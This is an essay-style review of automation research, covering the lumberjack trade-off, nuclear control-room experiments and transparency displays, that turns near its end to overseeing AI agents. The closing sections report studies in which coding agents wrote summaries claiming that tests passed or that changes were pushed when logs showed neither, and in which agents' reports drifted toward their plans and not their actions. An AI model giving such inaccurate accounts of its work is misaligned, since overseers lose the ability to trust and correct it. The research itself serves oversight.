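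Tatasciore and colleagues (2020), in *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation*, tested more directly whether recovery worsens when automation starts choosing actions, and found that it did not. Students tracked the position and behaviour of other vessels in a submarine simulation. Some had automation that gathered and analysed information, while others had automation that recommended decisions. Late in the task, the researchers either removed the automation unexpectedly or had it give wrong advice. The students with recommendations had performed better and reported lower workload, and their awareness and return to manual work were no worse than the other group's.

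A 2022 master's thesis tested the lumberjack prediction with simulated drones. Every participant worked with low, medium and high degrees of automation. The automation was reliable for one group and failed for the other. Both the degree of automation and its reliability affected performance, but the study found no interaction between them.

The missing interaction matters because the lumberjack effect is an interaction between failure and degree of automation. Suppose a failure lowers performance by 10 points at a low degree of automation. Under the lumberjack account, the loss would be larger at a high degree, perhaps 30 points. Without an interaction, failures still do damage and automation still helps, but the loss is about 10 points in both cases. Interactions usually take more participants to detect than main effects, so one student experiment can't show that the extra loss is absent.

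### Where drivers look

Researchers can measure the early steps in the chain on real roads by studying partly automated cars, which steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared this kind of driving with manual driving. With the automation on, drivers looked less at the road and mirrors and more at other things. The overall difference was 0.51 standard deviations, a medium effect by the usual convention, and they found no sign that unpublished results had distorted it.

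Vasta and Biondi counted looks at the instrument panel as looks away from driving, although a driver may look there to see what the automation is doing. That can't account for the whole shift, because looks at other places off the road also increased, by 0.40 standard deviations, while looks at the road and mirrors fell by 0.62 standard deviations.

There is less evidence that drivers use the time for other tasks. Activities such as texting increased by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, but most of that came from three simulator samples, where the increase was 0.76. In seven samples from real roads, it was 0.11 and not statistically significant. The results on other tasks also showed signs of publication bias: studies that found no effect may have been less likely to be published.

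In some individual studies, drivers who already knew the system did more unrelated things while it was on than drivers who were new to it. This is consistent with complacency learned through experience, but experience was not randomly assigned, and people who like to use their phones may also be more drawn to cars that steer themselves.

These studies show that people look away from a task when a machine is doing it, but not that they look away more with each further step in automation. They also don't measure what happens when the car makes a mistake.

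### Turning the chain into a predictive model

Software developed for NASA makes parts of this account precise enough to test. Its robotic arm version simulates an operator who divides their gaze among several displays. How soon the operator notices a change depends on how conspicuous and expected it is, how far it is from where they are looking, and how busy they are.

The simulated operator looks at the arm's path less often when the automation is steering, because the arm moves more smoothly and a failure seems less likely. The operator therefore takes longer to notice when the arm leaves its path. The model combines the attention and complacency explanations and doesn't rely on the generation effect.

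Its developers compared its predictions with the results from the 36 participants in the robotic arm experiment and report a correlation of .97. They seem to have calculated it from the averages for three conditions: manual control, a display of the recommended path, and automatic control. With only three points, a correlation of .97 has a two-tailed p value of about .16, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

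A later version of the model, for long space missions, takes as inputs the automation's degree and reliability, how noticeable a failure is, and whether the automation then gives wrong advice or none. The developers tested it with people who operated the robotic arm while looking after the same kind of life-support system the Berlin students used. At the end of the experiment, the life-support aid unexpectedly gave no diagnosis or guidance. The model's predictions correlated at .99 with the time people took to detect faults and at .88 with total repair time.

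These figures come from four conditions, which gives p values of about .01 for detection and .12 for repair. The conditions varied whether the aid was present and how automated the other task, the robotic arm, was, but not how much the failing aid did. The test supports the model's predictions about losing an aid while busy with another task. It doesn't test whether losing a more automated aid hurts performance more, because the developers built that assumption into the model.

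### Which links have direct evidence

Researchers have measured attention directly by tracking eyes in cars and counting clicks in the life-support simulation. The car studies show that people look away when automation takes over. Comparisons between people who had and hadn't seen an aid fail also directly support the effect of experience on checking.

It is less certain that checking less leaves supervisors with an outdated picture of the system. Researchers have measured awareness with questions, and the results are mixed. Full automation reduced understanding in the 1995 experiment, but automated decisions went with better awareness in the 1999 one. Supervisors can also open a reading without understanding it.

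It is still an inference that an outdated understanding of the situation causes slow or wrong recovery. In these experiments, changing the automation also changed what people did, what they practised and how much time they had, and any of these could have affected recovery. To isolate the effect of awareness, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same agent, bring only one group up to date just before a failure, and compare how quickly each group repairs the site.

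None of the experiments isolates the generation effect either. A direct test would give two groups of engineers the same logs and the same amount of time. One group would choose a fix before seeing the agent's, and the other would read the agent's recommendation first. Both groups would then apply the fix themselves. If the group that chose first later recovered better without the agent, the choice itself would matter. If both groups recovered equally well, the results from 1999 and 2012 would suggest looking instead at what people lose when they no longer carry out the work.

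## The case that the trade-off fails for trained operators

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students who had learned the task a few hours or days earlier. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology argue that the lumberjack effect does not carry over to professionals. They accept that the 2014 results may help predict performance on simple tasks, but object to applying them to places like nuclear control rooms, where licensed crews follow written procedures and often deal with several problems at once.

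### The four experiments without students

In a 2018 commentary, Jamieson and Skraaning took the four experiments without students out of the 2014 table and looked at them separately. Their taus were:

| Participants and year | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, working outside their own specialty (2009) | −.816 | none | 0 |
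| Active-duty military personnel, doing a task imagined for the future (2007) | 0 | none | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers (2005) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots (2001) | +1 | none | none |

The lumberjack effect should produce positive values for routine performance and negative values for awareness and return-to-manual performance. Here the four routine values average +.05, compared with +.51 for all the experiments, and every awareness value is zero. Only the controllers' experiment has a value for return-to-manual performance, which is also zero, so the meta-analysis has only one value for how well anyone other than a student recovers.

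Jamieson and Skraaning complain that Onnasch and colleagues gave designers of complex workplaces no warning about this, and the table supports their complaint. The table is much weaker evidence that the trade-off is absent in such workplaces, because small experiments tend to produce ties and two of these were tiny. Mica Endsley, who defends the lumberjack effect, points out that the 2009 experiment had six participants and the 2007 one had three in each condition. She says that in both, people tended to do worse with more automation in the conditions where one would expect it (p = .16 and p = .07). These trends don't establish the effect, but they show that a tau of zero means little with so few people.

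The pilots' row also leaves out the icing experiment's most relevant result, that wrong information did more harm when the display also gave commands. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves describe the experiment as using commercial pilots, a full-scope simulator and complex scenarios, so it comes closer than the other three to the kind of test they ask for. The harm in the experiment came from following bad advice, though, and not from losing the automation.

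### Whether real work has a level of automation

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can say how automated a real job is. They cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had based their written policies on a simple scale of automation levels. Several of them dropped the scale after using it for a while. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system on and off independently, and the combinations can't be ranked from least to most automated.

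Their other example is an anecdote from oil drilling. At a 2014 workshop, the chief software architect of a production group at Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, described two well-known lists of automation levels and asked whether anyone found the concept useful. Nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was there, stood up to check that he had understood.

The most detailed evidence comes from nuclear power. In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning presented their reanalysis of data from four studies by the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. Other researchers had run the studies between 1998 and 2009.

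In the 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios by complexity and by how much of the work automation did. The designers believed that the degree of automation in real life is linked to the task, so they let automation and task vary together. This kept the scenarios realistic, but if operators did worse in a highly automated scenario, the cause could have been either the automation or the difficulty of the scenario.

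Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the experts' sorting against records of what the automation had done. A nuclear plant has many automatic devices. Some hold a temperature or pressure steady, some act when a value approaches a safety limit, and some switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence. The records showed how many of these devices were involved in a scenario, how long they were active, and how much operators did by hand in their place.

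They tried subtracting manual work from automatic activity, using durations instead of counts, combining the two, and scoring each type of device separately. The scores disagreed with one another, and none reproduced the experts' sorting. A scenario could be classified in almost any way, depending on the formula. They ask whether the level of automation is "an abstraction without root in reality".

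That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The rules for ranking degrees of automation compare two systems that do the same task, all else being equal, and the six scenarios involved different tasks. Counting device activity also measures how busy the machine is rather than how automated it is. An agent that runs 40 commands to free up disk space isn't more automated than one that restarts a server with a single command, if both act without asking. The next two Halden studies did rank versions of one procedure system by degree of automation, using the four stages.

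The argument is stronger against comparisons between whole workplaces. A control room contains dozens of automatic devices, each with its own level of automation at each stage. Given two control rooms, each will usually be more automated than the other in some respects, like the agents at (2, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 0), so neither ranks above the other. A designer can still use the ranking to choose between two versions of one tool, but a regulator probably can't use it to limit the degree of automation of an entire plant.

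### The search for crews that had lost track

The 2009 study tested directly for the out-of-the-loop problem. The automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power and did basic monitoring, and the operators stepped in when something failed. They had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant, so the study seems a good test of whether professionals lose track of what the machine is doing.

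An expert on the plant watched the crews and pressed buttons to record when a crew seemed to fall out of the loop and when it recovered. The researchers also looked for unusually poor awareness and performance scores, and they had video, simulator logs and operator interviews. After several rounds of filtering, 17 probable out-of-the-loop events remained, and experts analysed each one. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the performance losses they had expected under high automation did not occur.

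The study varied the displays, the staffing and the difficulty of the scenarios, but it apparently had no less automated condition. The seventeen probable events might therefore be more or fewer than the same crews would have had running the plant by hand. Searching for outliers is also a poor way to detect a general slowdown, though it works well for finding a crew that is badly lost. If high automation delayed every crew by two minutes, the search would miss the delay because no crew would stand out.

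### Two experiments with automated procedures

Nuclear operators do much of their work from written procedures. A computerised procedure system guides them through the steps and, in its more automated versions, carries out some of them. Two experiments from 2002 varied how much of this work such a system did.

One study took place at a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Routine work was more efficient with the automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < .014), and the degree of automation had no effect on awareness, workload or performance when the automation failed. F compares the differences between conditions with the random variation in the data. The 2 and 10 depend on the number of conditions and participants, and if everyone worked in every condition, they imply three conditions and only six participants.

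The study found a benefit from the automation and no drawback, but with six participants, a drawback would have to be very large to show up. Jamieson and Skraaning say that most of the participants were engineers and not licensed operators, although a later table in the same talk lists them as licensed. The participants worked alone rather than in a crew and didn't have to use the procedure system.

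The dispute centres on the other experiment. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) used it to test the lumberjack predictions on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces how an entire plant works. Eight crews of three operators each worked through four scenarios, once by hand and once with each of three increasingly automated versions of the procedure system.

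Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system. Over about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the large relief valves closed again. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The procedure system couldn't go on to the next step, because the plant didn't meet the conditions for it. The crew could solve the problem by closing a separate block valve.

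Then a second fault, such as a leak in the turbine hall, brought the relief system into actual use. If the crew didn't close the block valve quickly, the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would fall fast. Later the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief valves again and exposed the stuck valve a second time. The stuck valve and the second fault differed between the four scenarios, and the researchers randomly assigned the scenarios to degrees of automation.

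| Measure | As the degree of automation rose | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant change | none reported |
| Task performance | No significant change | none reported |
| Workload | No significant change | none reported |
| Situation awareness | Improved | F(3,63) = 2.68, p ≈ .05 |
| Cooperation with the automation, as operators rated it | Got worse | F(3,63) = 14.69, p < .01 |
| Out-of-the-loop difficulty, as operators rated it | Got worse | F(3,63) = 5.12, p < .01 |

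Jamieson and Skraaning put most weight on the awareness result because it runs against the lumberjack prediction, but the result is not clear-cut. The overall test, which checks only whether the four conditions differ in any way, gave F = 2.68 (p ≈ .054). This is just short of the 2.75 or so needed for significance at the 5% level with these numbers of conditions and operators. A separate test for a steady rise in awareness from one degree of automation to the next was significant (p = .01).

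The size of the effect also depends on the test. Beside the overall result, the slides of the 2018 talk give a partial eta-squared of .30, which is the effect's share of the variation that remains once other known sources are set aside. But the overall F of 2.68 gives 3 × 2.68 ÷ (3 × 2.68 + 63), or .11. A footnote to the 2018 commentary indicates that the .30 belongs to the test for a steady rise. That test is reasonable, since the lumberjack account predicts a steady fall. Awareness on this measure probably did rise, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that operators disliked the more automated versions.

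### A stuck valve and a working aid

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. The most important objection is that the failure was in the plant, where a valve stuck open, while the procedure system worked as designed. Wickens and colleagues say a test of the lumberjack effect would remove the procedure system without warning, or have it suggest a wrong step or fail to report the valve. They find it plausible that an aid which keeps working would help a crew manage a plant fault, and would help more if it did more.

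Jamieson and Skraaning reply, most fully in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), that this definition of failure is too narrow. They review three aviation incidents that don't fit it, and argue that failure should also include cases in which the automation works as its designers intended but something it depends on has gone wrong. Endsley rejects nearly everything else about the experiment, but she agrees with them on this and considers the stuck valve representative of many real automation failures.

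The stuck valve is a realistic failure, but these crews never lost the automation, so the experiment can't overturn the 2014 result for return-to-manual performance. It shows that crews with highly automated procedures did not respond measurably worse to a fault that blocked the procedures. The equivalent for the ordering site is an agent whose restart routine stops because the database is full. The agent can't solve the engineer's problem, but it is still available and hasn't reported the problem as solved.

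The crews also had some warning, because the opening test gave them a chance to discover the stuck valve before it mattered. By the second scenario they had already seen a stuck valve, so it was no longer the kind of surprise that Wickens expects to do the most damage. Endsley thinks this repetition could have hidden a difference between the conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the solution was still far from obvious. Some crews never found it, and others found it in one scenario and were slow to apply it in the next. That means the crews didn't all do too well for a difference to show, but the second scenario still didn't test how they would handle the kind of surprise Wickens describes.

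Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and they quote the 2020 paper to that effect, although the 2018 commentary lists a zero for routine performance in what seems to be the same experiment. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off, so a full test must measure both routine performance and the handling of failures. Jamieson and Skraaning treat the predictions as separable. A study that measures only how people handle failures can still test whether more automation makes them worse at it.

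They are right about the logic, but faster routine work would have been a sign that the more automated versions changed the crews' work. If those versions barely changed it, nobody would expect them to affect recovery. The operators' ratings partly make up for the missing routine measure. Cooperation scores fell sharply as the degree of automation rose, so the operators clearly noticed a difference between the versions.

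### What the awareness questionnaire captured

After each scenario, the operators rated the importance of particular process parameters, such as a pressure or a water level, on a six-point scale. The researchers reduced each rating to important or unimportant and counted how often the ratings matched experts' judgements.

Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. To respond to a failure, the operator needs to know the position. Wickens and colleagues also think the questionnaire partly measures general knowledge of the plant.

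General knowledge is unlikely to explain the rise, because the same operators worked at all four degrees of automation and didn't know more about nuclear plants on the runs with more automation. More likely, the automated procedures drew their attention to the parameters that mattered. That would be a benefit, but a smaller one than knowing the state of the plant from minute to minute.

Endsley also notes that operators filled in the questionnaire at the end, when they might have worked out what had happened, so it could miss a long period of confusion in the middle. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the stuck valve was a problem throughout the scenario, not a single event to recall afterwards. They chose the questionnaire because stopping the simulation to ask questions interrupts the work.

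In defence of the questionnaire, they explain that Halden researchers developed it as a cheaper substitute for tracking operators' eyes. In two studies, the eye-tracking scores had correlated with an established awareness measure at a little over .5, which means the two measures share only a little over a quarter of their variation. That correlation is little evidence for the questionnaire, which asks operators to judge importance from memory.

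Jamieson and Skraaning also accuse their critics of a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis counted errors of omission and commission as signs of lost awareness. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't improve the questionnaire. The experiment gives no sign that automation reduced the operators' awareness, but it can't show that they understood the plant better when they needed to.

### Operators who rated the automation badly

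The operators reported worse cooperation with the automation and more out-of-the-loop difficulty as the system did more. Wickens and colleagues argue that these reports bear most directly on the lumberjack effect and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave them too little weight. They question why researchers would collect operators' opinions if those opinions had nothing to offer designers.

Jamieson and Skraaning give several reasons for caution. The operators may have disliked an unfamiliar system, distrusted automation in general, or picked up on what the experimenters expected. In addition, the lumberjack model predicts performance, workload and awareness, but not how well people feel they are cooperating with a machine.

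Shayne Loft, a psychologist whose group used the submarine simulation described earlier, agrees with Wickens on this point. Experienced operators manage their workload by putting some tasks first, dropping others and accepting results that are good enough, which requires knowing roughly how close they are to their limit. When they say a system makes them feel out of the loop, Loft takes it as a warning that one more demand or surprise might have been too much, even if their measured performance held up. He would combine what operators say with observation, diaries and accident reports.

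His reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. If the crews had been making up for bad automation with extra effort, one might expect them to report a higher workload, but they didn't. Researchers would have had to give the crews more than they could handle to find out whether they were near their limit.

The workload result is also a problem for the other side, since more automation is supposed to make routine work easier. Another nuclear experiment, *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, found no reduction in workload. It compared two versions of an automated emergency procedure, and its operators were students working alone. In one version, the automation acted when the operator told it to. In the other, it acted by itself except in particular situations, and the operator approved only critical decisions.

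The students felt more rushed with the version that acted on its own. Their average rating of time pressure rose from 19 to 28 out of 100, though the rise in overall workload, from 22 to 25, was not significant. Yet they responded faster to a second task, in about 10 seconds instead of 12.5. Perhaps the automation left them more time but set a pace they felt they had to keep up with.

Students whose automation waited for instructions reported a lower workload than students in an earlier experiment who had no automation, 22 against 31. The earlier students worked in crews of three on a somewhat different task, so automation may not explain the gap. The participants were also novices, so the experiment can't show how professionals respond. It does suggest that some automation can lighten the work and that further automation can bring time pressure back, a more complicated pattern than a steady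 decline.

### What eight crews can rule out

Wickens and colleagues also point out that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in failure performance. By a rough calculation, an experiment that compares two conditions in eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a delay caused by high automation only if the delay averages about 70 seconds or more. This assumes that the delay varies between crews with a standard deviation of one minute. The experiment would probably miss an average delay of 30 seconds, which could matter a great deal when a reactor is losing coolant.

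Jamieson and Skraaning concede that the statistical power may have been somewhat low for response time and task performance. They then added comparable data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The degree of automation again had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70), and they put the power of this larger analysis at .94. This is the best of their answers to the five objections. But power depends on the size of the effect, so an analysis with .94 power to detect a large effect can still have a poor chance of detecting a small one.

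Noisy data could easily produce a p value of .78 even if automation had a modest effect. The value also doesn't mean there is a 78% chance that automation makes no difference.

Loft therefore proposes that researchers use Bayes factors in new experiments and in reanalyses of existing experiments with professionals. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Unlike a non-significant p value, it can provide evidence that there is no effect. On the scale Loft uses, a factor above 3 counts as weak evidence, above 5 as moderate and above 10 as strong.

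Suppose crews take 5 seconds longer on average to close the block valve when they have the most automated procedures. One hypothesis is that automation causes no delay, and the other is that it causes a delay of 30 seconds. The observed 5 seconds is 5 away from the first prediction and 25 away from the second. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the Bayes factor in favour of no delay is:

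Bayes factor = e^((25² − 5²) ÷ (2 × standard error²))

When the observed difference is 5 seconds, a small experiment with a standard error of 30 seconds gives a likelihood ratio of e^0.33, or 1.4, in favor of no delay over a 30-second delay, which is almost no evidence. A larger experiment with a standard error of 10 seconds gives e^3, or about 20, which is strong evidence against a 30-second delay. The difference is far from significant in both experiments, so a reader who saw only the p values could not tell which one provided strong evidence.

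Jamieson and Skraaning are wary of the method because its results can depend on what researchers assume beforehand. In the example, if the rival hypothesis is a delay of 10 seconds, the observed 5 seconds lies exactly halfway between the two predictions, so the Bayes factor is 1 however large the experiment is. Real analyses usually spread the rival hypothesis over a range of delays, but researchers still have to choose that range. The two camps could agree on it before seeing the data, for example by asking operators how long a delay would endanger the plant.

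Without such an analysis, the title of the 2020 paper is too strong. The evidence supports a more modest claim that Jamieson and Skraaning make elsewhere, that experiments in realistic settings have so far shown no reliable pattern of effects from the degree of automation. It also fits their view that whoever predicts an effect has to demonstrate it, and that a rule offered to designers as universal should be observable in the settings they design for.

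### Training, crews and equipment

The evidence both sides cite can't show why Halden's operators might differ from Berlin's students. The Halden operators had licences, but they also worked in crews of three, followed written procedures and had many displays besides the automation's own. A colleague may catch what one operator misses, and a relief valve's display may show that it is open even if the procedure system reports otherwise. If the teamwork or the displays protected the Halden crews, a highly trained person working alone with a single source of information could be as vulnerable as a student.

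Endsley cites a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and finds that in 58% of them, pilots were out of the loop or had lost awareness. This shows that trained operators can still have these problems. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which pilots took over without trouble, and it doesn't compare aircraft with more and less automation, so it can't show that the risk rises with the degree of automation.

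The studies in this dispute also did not test the case that Wickens and colleagues asked for, in which licensed crews lose a highly automated procedure system without warning or receive a wrong step from it.

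## The case that better displays can remove the cost

Wickens thinks designers can avoid much of the lumberjack effect without automating less. He argued for this in five steps in his NASA talk. The first four describe the effect. Automation helps, but it can fail, and people who have lost awareness may then respond poorly. Both the benefits and the problems grow with the degree of automation. The fifth step is that transparency, a display of what the automation is doing and why, supports awareness and so reduces the problems. This step follows only if lost awareness causes the poor recovery, and Wickens concedes that the 2014 meta-analysis did not establish that it does.

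Wickens gives two reasons why people may not understand what a machine is doing. The first is that they no longer make the choices themselves (the generation effect). The only remedy is to hand some choices back, which gives up part of the automation's benefit. The second is that they can't see what the machine is doing. A good display can fix that without changing the automation, which Wickens calls a "free lunch". For the shop's engineer, the first remedy would mean choosing some of the fixes by hand again, and the second would mean getting a better screen while the agent still chooses them all.

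### Three levels of transparency

The best-known model of what such a screen should contain comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) applied situation awareness to intelligent agents, which at the time meant software such as route planners for military robots. The model's three levels resemble Endsley's three levels of awareness.

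| Level | What the display shows | For the failing website |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current actions and plans | The agent is restarting the server and will then check the error rate |
| 2 | Reasoning | Memory use is at 94%, and a restart fixed a similar fault last month |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, with their uncertainty | The errors should stop within two minutes, but may return |

An engineer who reads all three levels might notice that the database is missing from the reasoning. But a display could meet the model's requirements and still not show that the database's disk is full. Wickens defines transparency more broadly, to include a clear picture of the raw data the automation is processing.

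### The altitude display

Wickens's main evidence comes from Fitri Trapsilawati's doctoral research in Singapore, which tested 48 people with experience of air traffic control. An aid recommended how to keep two aircraft apart, for example by telling one of them to climb. After several blocks in which the aid was always right, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one of the two aircraft into conflict with a third. Half the participants had only a radar screen, which shows aircraft from above. The other half also had a display that showed each aircraft's altitude from the side.

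The altitude display improved routine performance a little and greatly reduced the drop in performance when the automation first failed. Participants who had it also answered questions about the airspace better. This is close to what Wickens hoped for, which was better routine performance without worse recovery from failure.

The result is somewhat uncertain because each person can provide only one observation of a first failure. If all 24 people in each group faced one such failure, the difference between 20 successes with the altitude display and 14 without it would not be statistically significant. The display also showed the airspace rather than the aid's reasoning, so it might have helped controllers who had no aid.

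The research also didn't include a less automated aid that failed, so it can't show whether the display removes the extra harm of a higher degree of automation or just makes every conflict easier to handle. Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment "remains to be done".

### Mixed results from other experiments

Reviews by Bhaskara et al. (2020), Sargent et al. (2023) and van de Merwe et al. (2024) indicate that transparency can improve awareness and help people use automation well, including when it fails. The definition of failure matters here too. In many of the experiments, participants manage simulated uncrewed vehicles and decide whether to accept an aid's plan. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, for example, an agent recommended a best and a second-best plan for every mission, at three levels of transparency.

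Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and their colleagues have used similar tasks, in which the aid works as designed but gives wrong advice because the commander's priorities, a vehicle's fuel or the weather has changed. A display can help by showing the assumptions behind the aid's plan. If the plan is based on clear skies and there is fog, the participant can reject the plan. Such experiments can show whether transparency prevents errors of commission, but they provide little evidence about return-to-manual performance because the aid never stops working.

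Other experiments test only whether people understand a display, which they would need to do before they could use it to recover. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret what a collision-avoidance system displayed in 16 traffic situations, at four levels of transparency.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the three-level model, write that people in their studies consistently performed better as agents became more transparent. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe reviewed the experiments on the model in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020) and found less consistent results. Performance sometimes improved as predicted, but not always from one level to the next. Most effects on workload were weak or not significant.

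The experiments provided the least evidence on awareness, which is supposed to produce the benefit. Three reported no awareness results, one found no effect, and one found some of the predicted effects. Skraaning and colleagues call these effects small but report an eta-squared of 0.6 to 0.7, which would be very large, so they probably mean 0.06 to 0.07. They also found, as Bhaskara and colleagues had independently, that experiments used the same level names for displays that showed different information. A finding that "level 2" helps on one interface may therefore not hold on another.

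### The same screen at every degree of automation

An experiment at Idaho National Laboratory suggests that a screen showing the state of the system may not protect people from recovering badly after a failure. It should protect them if they recover badly because they can't see that state. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) had 16 laboratory employees run a simulated chemical plant with heated tanks, pumps and valves. Each employee worked by hand and with three kinds of automation. The intermediate version proposed actions for the operator to confirm, the adaptable version let the operator choose which parts of the plant to automate, and the automatic version ran everything.

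| Measure | Manual | Intermediate | Adaptable | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds out of range in the minute after a change in demand | 8.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Seconds out of range after a pump fault | 5.8 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 16.7 |
| Awareness of recent events, out of 6 | 5.81 | 5.74 | 5.74 | 5.73 |

This is the lumberjack pattern, and it appeared even though all four versions displayed the same levels, temperatures and trend lines. Awareness scores hardly differed between the versions, but the questions were easy and most people scored close to the maximum, so the scores could have failed to show a real difference.

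Some of the delay arose simply because operators in automatic mode had to switch the faulty pump to manual before adjusting it, while those in manual mode could adjust it immediately. The experiment also wasn't designed to test transparency, because no version explained the automation's reasoning and none hid the plant data for comparison. It shows that raw data on the screen doesn't guarantee good recovery, even for people who have practised for hours and know that faults will occur. The 2014 meta-analysis also found no clear effect of display design, though it covered few experiments.

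More information also takes more attention. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 simulator experiment at Halden as evidence that information about the automation's inner workings can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. They point out that some automation works best when nobody notices it. A car's electronic stability control corrects a loss of grip silently, and drivers don't need to follow what it does.

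Boeing took the same approach when it left MCAS, the software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX, out of the pilots' manual. When a faulty sensor triggered it, the pilots had to counteract a system they could not see. Hiding automation is reasonable only if people will never have to step in when it fails, and stepping in is part of an agent supervisor's job.

### When the agent writes the display

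In these experiments, designers decided what the screen would show. An AI agent writes its own plan, reasoning and final summary, using the same language model that chooses its actions. These texts can be wrong, as a faulty gauge's reading can, and they can also describe checks that never took place.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' accounts with their actions in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. Software had logged each action as it happened, independently of what the agent wrote. On average, an agent's final message referred to about 9% of its actions. The researchers then gave a language model only the final message and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.20 for overlap with the log, where 1 is a perfect match.

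The 9% is largely a result of short messages and strict counting. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of the actions (4 ÷ 59). If an agent reads ten configuration files and then writes "I read the configuration files", nine of the ten reads count as omitted. The method also gives an unmentioned file read the same weight as an unmentioned deletion, though an engineer may only need to know about the deletion.

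False claims are a more serious problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. One agent wrote that all tests had passed, although it had searched the test files without running them. Another wrote that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log showed no such command. The 99 claims came from those that simple matching rules could not settle, so they were probably harder to confirm than most, and the proportion without support may not hold for agents' claims in general.

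The study also tested whether agents' reports drift towards their original plans. It scored each report as follows:

drift = share of the report's steps that match the plan, in order − share that match the log, in order

Suppose an agent plans to read the website's logs, change a setting and run the tests. It does the first two but reports doing all three. All three reported steps match the plan and two match the log of the agent's actions, so the score is 1 − 0.67 = +0.33.

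The median score was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the actions. But scores rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of .55. Some of that correlation comes from how the measures are defined. When an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the score can't rise above zero. However, the definitions don't force the score to be positive when an agent abandons its plan, and in the sessions with the largest departures the typical report did resemble the plan more than the actions.

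This is a problem for supervisors who use the plan to predict what the agent will do, as Mitchell and colleagues say experienced developers do. An engineer may find that the report matches the plan even though the agent did something else.

### Whether reading the account helps

An accurate account helps only if the supervisor reads it, and raw reasoning is hard to read. DeepSeek R1 is a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. In user studies reported in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants found this reasoning more demanding and more frustrating than summaries or explanations of it. Readable text has risks too. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) warns that plausible plans can mislead people into trusting the result, and some participants in its study failed to notice that an agent had chosen an itinerary that conflicted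 with the task's requirements.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people catch errors. It reports three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

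The next study compared summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took almost nine minutes per task with the checklist and six and a half with the flowchart. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Showing what an agent did and why, as the first two levels of Chen's model require, can therefore make a mistake more convincing.

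In the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record of the agent's work and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Participants judged the agent's answers on four tasks with this interface and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. They judged correctly 37 out of 48 times (77%) with the new interface and 35 out of 48 times (73%) with the ordinary one.

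That small gain came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct answers, which they had done twice with the old interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They found errors faster with the new one, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the old one. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

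The higher confidence may have come from the checklist's green ticks. The researchers made the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as met still got a tick. Any display built from an agent's account will have this problem.

### Evidence the agent did not write

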